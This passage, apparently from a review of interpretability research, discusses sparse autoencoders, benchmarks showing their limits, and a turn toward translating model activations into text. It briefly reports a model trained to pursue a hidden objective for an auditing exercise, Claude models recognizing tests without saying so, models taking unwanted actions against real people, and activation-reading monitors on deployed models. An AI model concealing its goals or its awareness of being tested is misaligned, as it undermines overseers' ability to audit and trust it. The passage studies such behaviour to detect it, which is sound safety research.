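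The overlaps can mislead, because a single pair of duplicates is enough to give a dictionary an overlap of 1. The design with little overlap had half its latents active, which is a dense code by Földiák's definition and hardly a fair test of sparse coding. The description score is also uncertain. Scores from a survey of 16 people correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey covered only two latents and 14 usable pictures. The study gives no reason to prefer one of these measures as the test of a true feature.

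### Detecting and steering known concepts

Another approach is to test whether the latents are useful, regardless of whether they are true. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of an autoencoder for the same model. Peng and colleagues report that the latents gave no overall advantage. The same held when labels were scarce or partly wrong, or when one answer was much rarer than the other.

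Latents should have helped under these conditions. An autoencoder computes its code from the activations, so the code cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do. But if a latent already stood for the concept, a classifier would need only a few examples to find that latent. Ng's group had made the same argument about images.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues' benchmark AxBench, also from 2025, tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts and artificial texts with and without them. The autoencoder detected the concepts less well than four simpler methods, including a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and a direct question to a language model. For steering, the researchers chose the latent that best predicted a concept and increased its activation while the model answered an unrelated request. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent,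 responded to the request and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, as did training the model on examples.

Steering Claude to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge had shown that a latent could affect behaviour, but not that it worked better than a sentence of instructions. The results are also evidence, though not decisive, against the hope for a full inventory, because a complete dictionary with reliable latents should have had a good detector for most of these concepts. The poor performance could mean that concepts were missing, that their latents had gaps, as in feature absorption, or that the researchers picked the wrong latents. Peng and colleagues cite later work in which steering improved with a better choice of latent.

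In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results and said it would make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and simple linear probes on the activations generalized better to new kinds of request than probes on latents did. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this research and Kantamneni's study, so the two judgements were not entirely independent. But both researchers had also helped develop several of the autoencoder designs, so they had little reason to want the method to fail.

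### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that these tests left out what autoencoders are best at, which is discovering concepts that no one has specified in advance. In detection and steering, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. A linear probe can detect sycophancy if someone supplies labelled examples, but it cannot help a researcher who has not thought to look for sycophancy.

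The position paper's main example is a method that Rajiv Movva and colleagues developed to explain, for example, why some news headlines attract more readers. They trained an autoencoder on vectors that represented whole headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description gave the researchers a hypothesis to test on the headlines, such as whether those about a certain subject receive more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct questions to a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Applied to the human ratings used to train chatbots, it showed that raters often preferred toxic responses. Movva is also a lead author of the position paper, so it partly defends its own authors' method.

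An unreliable latent does less harm here than in detection because it only has to suggest the right idea. Researchers can then label the data for that concept and discard the latent. Success therefore does not support the second expectation, because the method can find patterns in headlines whether or not the language model uses its latents as concepts.

Researchers use circuit tracing to make stronger claims about a model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a form of transcoder to follow how Claude produced particular answers. In one rhyming couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this with interventions. Few people would have thought to train probes for the two steps the model used to add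 36 and 59. One group of latents represented a last digit of 5, another represented the sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, and together they gave 95.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to audit models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, so the exercise did not isolate what the autoencoders contributed.

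Researchers can make discoveries with an incomplete dictionary, since one good latent can reveal a plan or a bias, which they can then check by other means. But if an auditor finds no latent for deception, the model may still represent deception in a way that the dictionary missed. Ruling something out requires a complete dictionary, which nobody has obtained.

### From inventories to explanations in words

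By the end of 2025 DeepMind's team had changed its aims as well as its methods. Nanda and Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress by results on test tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on this change was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect that it was being tested.

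In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research orientations. The others include solving practical safety problems, studying how models change during training, and having models interpret themselves. The survey also lists the difference between a useful interpretation and a true one as an open problem.

Anthropic's team, which had done the most to popularize sparse autoencoders, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. Another is that models have taken unwanted actions against real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. It has proved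 difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but feasible to translate its activations into ordinary language.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation vector x into a passage of text, and the second uses only that text to produce a reconstruction x̂. Reinforcement learning trains both to bring x̂ close to x. The method is still an autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the sparse code. It therefore needs no fixed dictionary, and unlike a sum of directions, a description can express how concepts are related. This loosely recalls Barlow's comparison between neural codes and writing.

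The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is still only a proxy for correct interpretation. It does not directly require the text to be true, or even readable, but in tests on three Claude models the explanations became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they indicated that the model had recognized some situations as tests without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. Such checks are still necessary because a language model can write a plausible explanation that goes beyond what the activation contains.

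Other tools read out single words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how a middle layer's activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text, and uses the estimate to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activations into clusters and making a separate estimate for each. In practice, the clustering was mostly a way to discard the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

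Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models already use tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
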